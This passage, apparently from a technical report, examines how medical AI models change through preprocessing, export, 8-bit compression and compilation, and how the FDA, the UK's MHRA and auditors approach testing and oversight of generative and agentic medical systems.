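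Preprocessing faults can also look like equipment faults. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. When the researchers squeezed each image to fit the model's square input, the mean absolute difference in head circumference was 49.45 mm, and every head was measured too small. When they kept the proportions and filled the remaining space with a border, the difference fell to 16.59 mm with the same model and images. A team that tried only the first method would have attributed far too much of the error to the probe. Even with the best preprocessing, though, a large gap remained.

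File formats can also affect performance. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* reports that performance dropped when mammograms were exported with 8 bits per pixel and recovered with 16. Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025), in *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, found a much weaker effect in pathology. They converted microscope slides to DICOM, which compressed the images a second time. A pathologist saw no difference between the versions. Of 64 combinations of data, resolution and model, each trained 50 times, 59 showed no significant change. In the worst case, accuracy fell by about 4% and AUC by 0.07, and a few results improved. These are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

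The remedy takes little effort. A maker can ship the preprocessing code and the model as one versioned unit, along with a few reference scans and the exact values the software should produce from them. Whenever a hospital installs or updates the software, it can then check in minutes that its results match those values.

### Data versions and random seeds

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a labelled dataset depends on the version of the labelling instructions, the labellers and the rule for settling their disagreements. If radiologists start counting very small collapses halfway through a project, the label "positive" changes meaning, although no file looks wrong. Data version control tools can store a fixed snapshot of the scans and labels, so that a training record points to one exact dataset.

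Training from an exact snapshot can still give different results, because training also depends on the random seed. Older experiments, summarised in *Measuring deep learning performance*, found that random elements in the training method could change accuracy by up to 10.8%, and hardware and software alone by up to 2.9%. More recent studies have looked at results for individual patients.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 models for their main experiments, 50 for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet the 50 models did not all give the same answer in 1.2% to 50% of cases, depending on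 the combination. The 50% figure, from breast ultrasound, is less alarming than it sounds, because a case is counted even if only one model gives a different answer. Still, the results for patients in the counted cases depend partly on which model the developer happened to keep.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose a more informative measure, the share of all pairs of retrained models that disagree about a patient:

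flip rate = number of pairs that disagree / (B(B − 1) / 2)

Here B is the number of retrained models. If 10 of 100 models raise an alarm and 90 don't, 900 of the 4,950 pairs of models disagree, so the flip rate is 18%. Miller and Blume trained each of their models 100 times to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. For neural networks, changing only the random seed moved individual risk estimates about as much as training on a different sample of patients. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, often performed as well on average and was considerably more stable. Miller and Blume suggest choosing the more stable model when accuracy is similar, which seems sensible.

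The choice of random seed can also make a test result look better than the performance to expect. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model that looks for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Across five training seeds, AUC ranged from 0.916 to 0.961 and sensitivity from about 80% to 88%. The main results table shows the seed with the highest AUC, though the paper gives the average as the performance to expect. A manufacturer that tested the best version and then retrained it for release could not assume that the test result still applied.

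Recording the seed helps, but it may not be enough to repeat a run. *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, a comparison of protein models, fixed every seed and still got varying outputs from one model. Turning on a setting that forces repeatable calculations removed the variation but made runs take about 1.2 times as long. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* records its image models well, including the seeds and this setting, but it set no seed for its survival models and acknowledges that nobody can reproduce those results exactly.

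Even when training is repeatable, the choice of model is just as arbitrary, because a different recorded seed would have given some patients a different answer. A recorded hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, can show that nobody has altered a model since it was tested. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, it can't show that the maker trained the model as the record describes, because an inspector usually can't repeat the training and get an identical file.

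### Export to an exchange format

Developers usually train a model in one software framework and run it in another. Many use ONNX, an open exchange format that describes a model as a network of standard operations. Exporting a model shouldn't change what it computes, but in the past it often went wrong. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, studied 200 reported problems with ONNX converters. About 75% of the defects arose while converting individual operations, and in a third of the failures the converted model no longer computed what the original did. Because the sample consisted of reported problems, it can't be used to estimate how often exports fail.

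More recent evidence is reassuring for common models. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) ran five public models through four current converters and compared each converted model's decisions with the original's on 7,854 everyday photographs or 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed any decision. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of changed decisions on such photographs is probably below 0.04% for each conversion.

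Rane also found five converter defects. In two cases the export appeared to succeed, but the model failed when the software tried to load it. One converter used less precise arithmetic by default, without warning, which changed nine decisions on one model. Converters for models used in cars have had worse faults. *Scalpel* (2025) reports mismatched parameters that led to inconsistent results or to outputs that weren't numbers.

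AI agents now do some of this work. In *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), an agent repaired duplicate names in one model and tried a simplification step on another, then dropped that step when the conversion failed. Both models eventually ran, but the researchers took these departures from the planned workflow as a reason to build in verification. *AIPC* (2026) describes an agent that writes a numerical comparison between the exported model and the original. The agent may also rewrite parts of a model that won't convert, sometimes preserving its function only approximately. A maker who allows this has to decide how close the approximation must be and log what the agent changed.

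### Compression to 8 bits

Trained models usually store each number in 32 bits. Compressing the numbers to 8 bits makes the model smaller and often faster, which is useful in a portable scanner. But 8 bits allow only 256 different values, so the converter has to spread them over a range. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Quantization for 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, give the usual formula:

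step = (highest value − lowest value) / (2^bits − 1)

The converter finds the highest and lowest values by running the model on a small set of calibration scans. If the values run from −6 to 6, each step is 12/255, or about 0.047. Rounding to the nearest step can move a value by up to half a step, about 0.024.

Suppose the collapsed-lung program's final score has this range, and a score of 1.00 or more raises the alarm. One patient's X-ray scores 1.01. The nearest available values are 0.988 and 1.035. The installed model rounds the score to 0.988, which is slightly closer, and does not raise the alarm. Real networks round at many layers, so the errors may cancel out or build up.

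Average accuracy can hide such changes completely. Imagine 10,000 test X-rays, 500 of which show a collapsed lung:

| | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Healthy X-rays correctly passed | 8,550 of 9,500 | 8,600 of 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |

In this example, compression corrects the program's errors in 50 cases and introduces errors in 50 others, so accuracy is unchanged. But the program now misses twice as many collapsed lungs, which measuring sensitivity would reveal. If the changes also cancelled out among the patients with collapsed lungs, only comparing individual cases before and after compression would reveal them.

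Qu and colleagues compressed seven models that outline organs on CT or MRI. This made the model files 2.4 to 3.9 times smaller and the models 2.1 to 2.7 times faster. They measured quality with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. The largest fall was from 0.901 to 0.895. They concluded that hospitals can safely use the compressed models, but their data do not establish this. They report only averages over 20 to 200 scans and up to 133 structures, which could easily hide one badly outlined structure. They also compared the original and compressed models after exporting and compiling both, so an error in those steps could have affected both equally.

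Some models lose far more accuracy when compressed. Chenna and Macherla (2026), in *Efficient AI Model Deployment Using Quantization Analysis Tool*, compressed ten networks that classify photographs. One fell only from 69.5% accuracy to 69.0%, but another fell from 77.1% to 37.4%, a failure large enough for any accuracy test to catch. They compressed one layer at a time to find the most sensitive layers, and keeping those at higher precision raised the second network's accuracy to 54.9%.

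Rane's results show changes that are hard to see in overall accuracy. One 8-bit version of a widely used network lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy but changed 4.07% of decisions, about 320 photographs. It corrected 102 errors, introduced 114, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the rest. Compressing the same network again with 256 different calibration images produced a version whose decisions differed from the first version's on 3.44% of photographs. The maker's records should therefore include the calibration scans.

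Where compression preserved accuracy, most changed decisions were on cases where the original model had only slightly favored one answer. Rane used this to design a check that needs only 200 cases. Before any conversion, the developer picks the cases with the smallest gap between the model's two most likely answers, and after conversion looks for changed decisions among them. This caught all 46 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test, with no false alarms among 35 exact conversions. Checking 200 random cases caught 42 of the 46. For the X-ray program, the developer would pick the 200 scans that score closest to the alarm threshold.

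Results from sorting photographs into a thousand possible labels are a poor guide to how often a yes-or-no alarm would change. Rane's sentence task is a better guide because it had only two answers. In that task, the 8-bit versions that kept their accuracy changed 0.3% to 2.1% of decisions. Somebody should repeat the experiment on medical images.

### Compilation, chips and integration

A compiler turns the model into instructions for a particular chip, often merging or reordering operations for speed. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes testing compilers with large numbers of artificial models. It counts as faults both crashes and outputs that differ by more than 0.001 between settings or devices. The tests need some tolerance because harmless reordering changes the rounding, but no single tolerance suits every use. Rane's full-precision conversions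 differed by up to 0.0045 without changing a decision, whereas a difference of 0.0005 could change the decision for a case that close to the threshold.

The chip can also change a model's answers. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same compressed file on different hardware. At full precision, all the devices gave the same answer on all 1,000 images. At 8 bits, two devices agreed on all 1,000 if they used the same low-level integer routine, but on only 958 to 965 otherwise. Accuracy was about the same on all these devices. But on a Qualcomm chip that ignored the scaling values in the file, accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message.

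Shin tested one unit of each device, so the exact figures may not hold for others. But a hospital that replaces only the computer beside the scanner could plausibly change the model's answer in about 4% of its cases. Compression may not make the model faster, as expected, since the 8-bit version ran at least 1.65 times more slowly than the original on two older or simpler processors.

A one-line error in the integration code can undo all this work. Rane warns that one converter's 8-bit models return raw codes instead of scores. In the example above, the model would return 149 instead of 0.988. If the hospital's software compared that code with the threshold of 1.00, nearly every patient would set off the alarm. Only a test of the whole chain would find the fault, because the model itself would match its tested version perfectly.

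### Aviation's method for preserving meaning

Aviation has gone further than medicine in specifying how a running model should match the trained one. European and American standards bodies have been drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Early papers based on interim drafts are now mainly of historical interest. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) identified semantics preservation (keeping the meaning of the trained model in the running one) as the draft's main aim for implementation. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) set out the path from model to description to hardware.

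Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, followed with a worked method and experiments at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. They treat three things as separate artefacts:

- **The trained model**, as it exists in the software that trained it.
- **The model description**, which defines every operation and connection but leaves out training matters such as the learning rate.
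- **The target model**, which is the running code together with its hardware and settings.

Development then follows two V-models in sequence, drawn as a W. The first V produces and verifies the trained model. The second rebuilds the model from the description, which provides the full specification that the first V lacks.

The method rests on a simple inequality:

error of the target model ≤ error of the trained model + largest difference between the two

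For a model that estimates a helicopter's weight, the designers allowed an average error of 0.07, and the trained model's was 0.053, leaving a margin of 0.017. If no output of the running code differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, the average error can't exceed 0.07. The engineers calculate such a margin for each performance measure and keep the smallest, which was 0.008 for this model. They then run both versions on the same inputs, which don't need to be labelled with correct answers, and compare the largest difference in output with that margin.

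Valot and colleagues tried the method on the weight model, using 4,288 test samples, and on a model of the loads on an aircraft, using 2,000.

| Number format | Largest difference, weight model (margin 0.008) | Largest difference, load model (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
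| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The 14-bit result for the load model looks inconsistent, because 0.01 is within the margin of 0.015, and the paper doesn't explain it, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Valot and colleagues didn't test 8-bit integers, but both models already failed at 10 bits, so the 8-bit compression that Qu and colleagues recommend for hospitals would very probably have failed here.

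The experiments also required manual work. The exported files always needed changes before the code generators would accept them, and the team had to rebuild the weight model by hand because it used an operation that no generator supported. The comparison covers only the test samples, and Valot and colleagues accept that this may not be enough. The guidance they followed is limited, even in aviation, to systems whose failure would have less critical consequences.

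Both helicopter models estimate a quantity. Valot and colleagues outline a different calculation for models that choose between categories, but they didn't test it. For the X-ray program, the calculation might start with a trained model that finds 450 of 500 collapsed lungs, with 12 of those 450 scoring within 0.024 above the threshold. If compression moves no score by more than 0.024, the installed model will still find at least 438 of the 500, or 87.6%. That meets a requirement of 85%, but for a requirement of 88% the maker would need a more precise format or a direct test.

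No published medical standard appears to require a case-by-case comparison of the trained and installed models. A manufacturer could do all the verification and record-keeping that IEC 62304 requires without making this comparison. The draft IEC 63450 might add such a requirement.

### What a matching model proves

Comparing the installed model with the trained one needs no labels, so a maker could run 100,000 archived X-rays through both before each release. Testing the installed model directly on patients whose condition is known gives stronger evidence, and may be simpler for a single device. But a precise test takes hundreds of patients with the disease, and the maker would need to repeat it for every new chip, compiler and compression setting. The maker could instead reserve this test for versions that behave differently from the trained model.

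If the installed model differs from the trained one, the old test results no longer fully apply, and the maker has to correct the conversion or test again. The installed model isn't necessarily worse, since some of Mayer and colleagues' results improved after conversion.

If they match, the maker can reasonably claim that the trained model's results also hold for the installed one, at least on inputs like those it compared. But a match doesn't show that either model is safe. Suppose the X-ray program had learned to detect collapsed lungs by recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat them. It would do well on archived scans of patients already under treatment but miss many of the untreated patients who most need it. The model installed in each hospital would have the same fault even if the conversion were perfect.

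## Tests of generative medical systems before clinical use

Testers can find a fault like the chest-drain shortcut only by running the program on the right patients. Testing a program that sorts X-rays is simple in principle, because testers can run it on scans that experts have already diagnosed and count the errors. Generative systems, most of which use a large language model, write text, hold conversations and sometimes take actions in hospital software. Their errors are much harder to count.

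Suppose a program reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge summary, the letter that tells the family doctor what happened in hospital. Testers cannot list all its possible outputs beforehand. An X-ray alarm can either miss a finding or raise a false alarm, but a summary can leave out an allergy, invent a diagnosis, or give the correct dose but the wrong drug. Two summaries with hardly a phrase in common may both be good, so somebody has to judge each one, and the test's reliability depends on how well they judge.

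The program may also write a different summary each time it reads the same record, because language models usually choose words partly at random. If it leaves out one patient's allergy in 5% of runs, ten runs have only a 40% chance of revealing the omission. Those ten runs still count as one patient when the team estimates an error rate.

The same model could also answer a patient's question about insulin, and a chat can gradually move from general information to instructions. Testing the intended use reveals little about other uses the product fails to block.

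Many makers build on a model from an outside supplier. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that this model can affect what the product refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running. If the supplier updates the model, the maker's test results apply only to the earlier version of the product.

### The FDA's discussion paper

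Manufacturers have had little official help with these problems, and ISO/TS 24971-2 does not cover generative devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is a discussion paper, not guidance, and contains 26 questions for the public.

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes, how independently the program acts and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The examples below are the FDA's, taken from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

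| What the program does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Lenz compares the axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. The match is loose, because independence affects whether anyone catches an error but not how often the program makes one. Two programs could have the same position on the grid even if one is wrong ten times as often. That is acceptable if the grid only sets how much evidence a maker needs, since nobody knows the error rate before testing.

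The FDA considers an instruction to be an instruction even if it comes with "talk to your doctor." The agency is also considering whether programs for patients carry more risk, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would missing an emergency.

For evaluation before sale, the FDA borrows from the way medicine examines and licenses doctors. No examiner tests a student on every case she will ever meet, and no maker can test every possible conversation. The first step of this "competency-based" approach is benchmarking, which means running the product through large sets of standard tests without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

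| Group | What testers might examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the program recognises emergencies, resists attempts to push it outside its intended use, and admits uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Current guidelines, follow-up questions, doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, clear language |
| Generalisability | Repeated runs, reworded questions, long conversations, different dialects and levels of literacy |
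| Acting with tools | Whether the program notices when a tool fails, and stops for human approval before an irreversible step |

Makers would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, not the underlying model alone. They would set the test methods and pass marks in advance. Anyone or anything judging the results, including a language model, would have to be independent of both the maker and the supplier of the underlying model.

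The second step is clinical confirmation. The options range from running the product on past patients' data to a prospective study, with silent trials, consultations with trained actors and clinicians' review of real cases in between. The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study.

When a question has no single right answer, makers might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). This is a sensible starting point, but equal error rates don't mean equal risk. Doctors tend to make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may catch them, whereas a faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

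Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative device. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 authorised AI devices is generative. Innolitics says the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation around a fixed protocol. The disagreement may be over whether such a hybrid counts as generative.

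### Comments and legal doubts

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the framework's two axes to decide how much evidence a maker needs, but not to create a new system for classifying devices. The Chamber asks for worked examples because makers and reviewers can't yet place a device on the grid consistently. It also warns that makers will design around any sharp boundary.

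The Chamber objects to broad claims of "competency" and wants results for defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This is its best point, because a high overall score could hide a dangerous weakness in one task. It also opposes presuming that programs for patients are riskier. It fairly points out that a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that immediately changes a dose, but a patient alone at home often has nobody to catch an error.

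Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". Owens welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring and was more worried about commercial chatbots, which the agency doesn't oversee. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

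The most consequential proposal is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to small companies, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of a program and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics is right that monitoring can reveal failures no one predicted, but only after patients have been exposed to them. The exchange is easier to defend for a program whose errors a clinician can reverse than for one that treats strokes.

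The FDA may also lack the power to make this exchange. The agency expressly left open whether its ideas fit its existing legal authority, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) treats the need for legislation as an unanswered question. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit current processes, but those for monitoring may need new powers. FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some doubts about effectiveness, though Lenz has found the agency reluctant to rely on it.

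Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also notes that the FDA does not explain which generative programs count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. Formal policy could take years. Meanwhile, many companies are building administrative tools that they believe fall outside the rules, and a program that drafts discharge summaries could be one of them.

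### How well test scores predict safe use

The oldest tests are sets of examination questions. They are cheap and easy to mark, but a model may have seen the questions in training, and strong models now get nearly all of them right. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 questions with "none of the other answers". The accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points, which suggests they had relied partly on familiar patterns.

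Graded conversations come closer to real use. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging the model's next reply, such as whether it advises emergency care. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60%, but its score fell by about a third when the researchers counted only the worst of 16 replies to each conversation. The lower score is more informative for a safety claim because a patient may get the worst reply.

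Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. On 34 widely agreed criteria, its judgements matched doctors' about as well as doctors' matched one another's. This is good evidence that the grading is reliable on those criteria, but weaker evidence for the other 48,000 or so, most of which were specific to one conversation. A company using its own model to grade its own products would also fail the FDA's proposed test of independence.

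Trained actors can play patients to test how a system handles a whole consultation. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues compared Google's AMIE system with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. All the consultations were by text chat, which many doctors are not used to, and this probably put them at a disadvantage. Actors also follow a script, so they are likely to be more consistent than frightened patients.

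None of these scores directly measures how much harm the errors could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined this using 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated how helpful or harmful each possible action would be, and the researchers scored 31 models against those ratings. The worst model gave advice with the potential for severe harm in about 22% of cases. Roughly three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test, which a grader who only looks for false statements would miss. Scores on existing benchmarks correlated only moderately with safety, at about 0.6, so the model that scores highest on them may not be the safest.

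The most worrying evidence comes from tests with members of the public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual methods at home. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply.

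The researchers then replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants and did not reproduce their failures. Developers can therefore use simulated patients to find faults cheaply, but not to show that a system is safe for real patients.

Current models are far stronger than those in these studies, so the scores are out of date. Newer models may also be better at drawing out missing details, but developers would need to test that with people.

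### Testing systems that use tools

An agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps, often by using other software. Suppose an agent prescribing an antibiotic requests the patient's allergy list, but the request fails. The agent treats the empty reply as "no allergies" and orders penicillin. Its final note may still read well. To find the fault, testers have to make the request fail on purpose and examine the whole sequence of actions.

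Small errors also compound over long sequences. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and nobody corrects them, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. Testing each step separately can therefore make an agent look better than it is. It can also make a good agent look worse, because the agent may notice and repair its own mistakes.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated medical record system with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by doctors. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of them. It completed 85% of the tasks that only required looking up information, but 54% of those that required an action, such as placing an order. Later models should do much better, but developers should still report the two figures separately, since a wrong order is usually harder to undo than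 a wrong answer.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Component Testing* why ordinary software tests are not enough for agents. An agent can act differently from the same starting point, and failures often arise from interactions between parts that each work alone. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to specify. The agent's surroundings also change, and its memory and updates can alter its behaviour after testing.

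Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers on validating agents. The main concern was the agent's behaviour in 105 of them, and whether the evidence stays valid over time in only 14. These counts measure the amount of research rather than its quality, and a single reviewer selected the papers. Still, the shortage of work on whether evidence stays valid is a serious problem for products whose central part can change without the maker's involvement.

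### When the supplier changes the model

A maker can reduce this dependence by contract. Innolitics recommends fixing the model version and requiring notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night, which could reveal an unannounced change. But a small test could easily miss a rare error.

The FDA has suggested a voluntary "master file". The model's supplier would give the agency confidential information, such as where the training data came from, how the model fails on medical tasks and how the supplier will announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing it. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to a maker of gel capsules sharing its ingredients with the regulator but not with the drug company.

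The file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe. Suppliers may see little reason to take part, because medical devices are a small share of their business and disclosure carries commercial risk. Even a complete file would describe only one version of the model, so its value would depend heavily on the promise to announce updates.

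### The UK's AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tried working through such problems with manufacturers before full authorisation. Its AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies study a product under the regulator's supervision. The MHRA chose five products for the pilot in December 2024:

| Product | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Philips' radiology software | Drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report |
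| SmartGuideline, from AutoMedica | Answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines |
| OncoFlow | Helps prepare care plans for people with cancer |
| Lenus Stratify | Predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will get worse |
| FAMOS, from Newton's Tree | Monitors other AI products in hospitals |

Not all of the products in the MHRA's pilot are generative. The pilot dealt with problems shared by different products, including how to handle invented statements in generated text, give clinicians explanations they can use, and monitor products after release. The MHRA published its findings in October 2025 for use by a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, and announced a second group of seven products.

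Taking part in the Airlock did not authorise any product. The programme is best understood as a way for the regulator and manufacturers to work out which evidence to ask for. Because it included so few products, all from companies that volunteered, its results can't show how often generative devices fail.

### One requirement from wording to monitor

Lenz criticises the FDA for discussing pass marks without explaining how makers should write the underlying requirements. One requirement for the discharge program, "never omit a recorded allergy from a discharge summary", shows why the way requirements are written matters so much.

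The word "recorded" in the requirement could mean an entry in the hospital's structured allergy list or a remark in a nurse's notes. Some entries are also out of date because later tests ruled the allergy out. The team therefore splits the requirement in two. The summary must contain every active entry in the allergy list, with the reaction. It must also mention any allergy that appears only in the notes, unless the record shows that doctors have ruled it out.

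The language model doesn't need to write the first part. Ordinary code can copy the list into the summary, and engineers can verify that code by conventional methods. "Never" is then a realistic requirement, provided the doctor can't delete the list by accident. Copying doesn't work for the notes, because someone or something has to understand a sentence like "came out in a rash after amoxicillin as a child".

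Suppose the hospital discharges 50,000 patients a year and 4% of them have an allergy that appears only in the notes. The team wants 3,000 such patients in its test set, so it has to search about 75,000 records, or 18 months of discharges. Two pharmacists read each record independently and settle their differences. The team also writes a separate set of difficult cases, with misspellings, brand names and allergies that the patient's mother has but the patient doesn't. It reports these results separately, because including them would distort the overall rate.

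The team decides that the program may miss at most 1 in 1,000 of these allergies, which would mean about two missed patients a year. By the zero-failure calculation, the team must find no omissions in the 3,000 cases to show this with 95% confidence. A program that misses 1% would produce about 30 omissions and clearly fail. The hospital might still want that program if doctors currently miss 5%, but the team would have to argue openly for a higher limit before the test. The team also needs a limit on invented allergies, because a program that listed every drug in the notes as an allergy would never omit one, and a false penicillin allergy can deprive a patient of the best treatment.

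A small separate program monitors the summaries by comparing each one with the allergy list and blocking any that omit an entry. To catch omissions of allergies recorded only in the notes, a pharmacist could check 100 random summaries a week, but only about four would involve such an allergy. If the summarizing system began to omit 1% of these allergies, the pharmacist would find one omission every 25 weeks on average. A better method would be to have another program search the notes for possible allergies and send those patients' summaries to the pharmacist. If it found all 40 or so relevant patients each week, the pharmacist would find an omission about every two and a half weeks.

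| Link | Allergies in the structured list | Allergies only in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The family doctor doesn't learn of an allergy and prescribes the drug | The same |
| Requirement | Include every active entry | Miss at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Design | Ordinary code copies the list | The language model reads the notes |
| Test | Conventional software tests | 3,000 patients, plus difficult cases |
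| Monitor | Block any incomplete summary | Search the notes and have a pharmacist check |

Even this careful work leaves much untested. The 3,000 patients came from one hospital, and staff elsewhere may write their notes differently. If the search program uses the same language model as the drafting program, both may miss the same sentence. Doctors who come to trust the summaries may stop reading the notes, and family doctors may not read the summary's allergy section. No test of the program can find an allergy that nobody recorded. The work also covers only one requirement, and the summary could still get the diagnosis, the doses or the follow-up appointment wrong.

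## Audits of development practice and regulatory files

The discharge program example assumed a careful team that gave the allergy requirement a definition, a test set and a monitor. Auditors check whether real companies and hospitals work this way. Because they examine records rather than the program itself, they can establish that a company set its pass mark before the test, or that a hospital assessed the risks before switching the program on, but not that the program is accurate.

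### How companies say they work

Companies rarely let outsiders see their development files, so there is little evidence about everyday practice. Laher and colleagues' workshops covered only two healthcare manufacturers. The Johner Institute, which reported separate specifications for auditors and developers, mostly sees companies that want help.

Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024), in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, give a fuller account from Finland, based on a method used at the software company Solita. They attribute much of the difficulty to a clash between software developers and regulatory staff. Developers are used to automated tools that deliver each new feature as soon as it is ready. Regulatory staff work with documents, often in separate tools, and expect a board to approve each change. Developers come to feel that regulatory staff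 slow them down, while regulatory staff see developers as undisciplined. Traceability probably suffers, because a link between a requirement and a test is less reliable if somebody reconstructs it weeks later.

Solita's "RegOps" approach builds compliance checks into the automated process that tests and releases software, so that developers deal with them with each change. For AI, Granlund and colleagues add seven stages, adapted from ISO/IEC 5338, from a feasibility study to retirement. They treat training data as a raw material that the team must be able to trace to its source. Code review can't fully check a model whose steps no human wrote, so reviewers also examine its architecture, training data and how the team tested it.

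Granlund and colleagues report that the method helped a real project identify risks specific to AI and prepare its regulatory submission. But they did not formally evaluate it, and they give no figures for defects, missing links or time saved. Two of the three authors work for companies in this business. Their account is decent evidence that a team can work this way, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

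To find that out, someone would have to inspect many companies against the same checklist. *A Process Assessment Model for AI-enabled Medical Device Software*, by Regan, Jayaneththi and Mc Caffery at Dundalk Institute of Technology in Ireland, provides one. It extends an older framework, MDevSPICE, which describes each development process by its purpose, expected outcomes, basic practices and the documents that prove someone carried them out. The researchers searched a database of British standards throughout 2024, found 19 that might be relevant, and combined requirements from several of them with FDA guidance and European law. Their model adds three processes to the framework, amends eight and leaves five unchanged. The three new processes, which include data engineering, are the ones Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues found missing from IEC 62304.

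An assessor applying the checklist to the collapsed-lung program could start with the version a hospital is running. The maker should be able to produce test results linked to that exact version and a note of any departure from the test plan, even a change in the order of the tests. The assessor would then ask for the data used to train this version, the rules for including scans, the list of possible biases, and the thresholds that trigger action after release. The maker is responsible for supplying any missing item.

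Regan and colleagues say that a better process leads to better software. This is a reasonable assumption, but they offer no evidence for it. They have built an auditing instrument but have not yet published any assessments of actual companies made with it.

### England's two clinical safety standards

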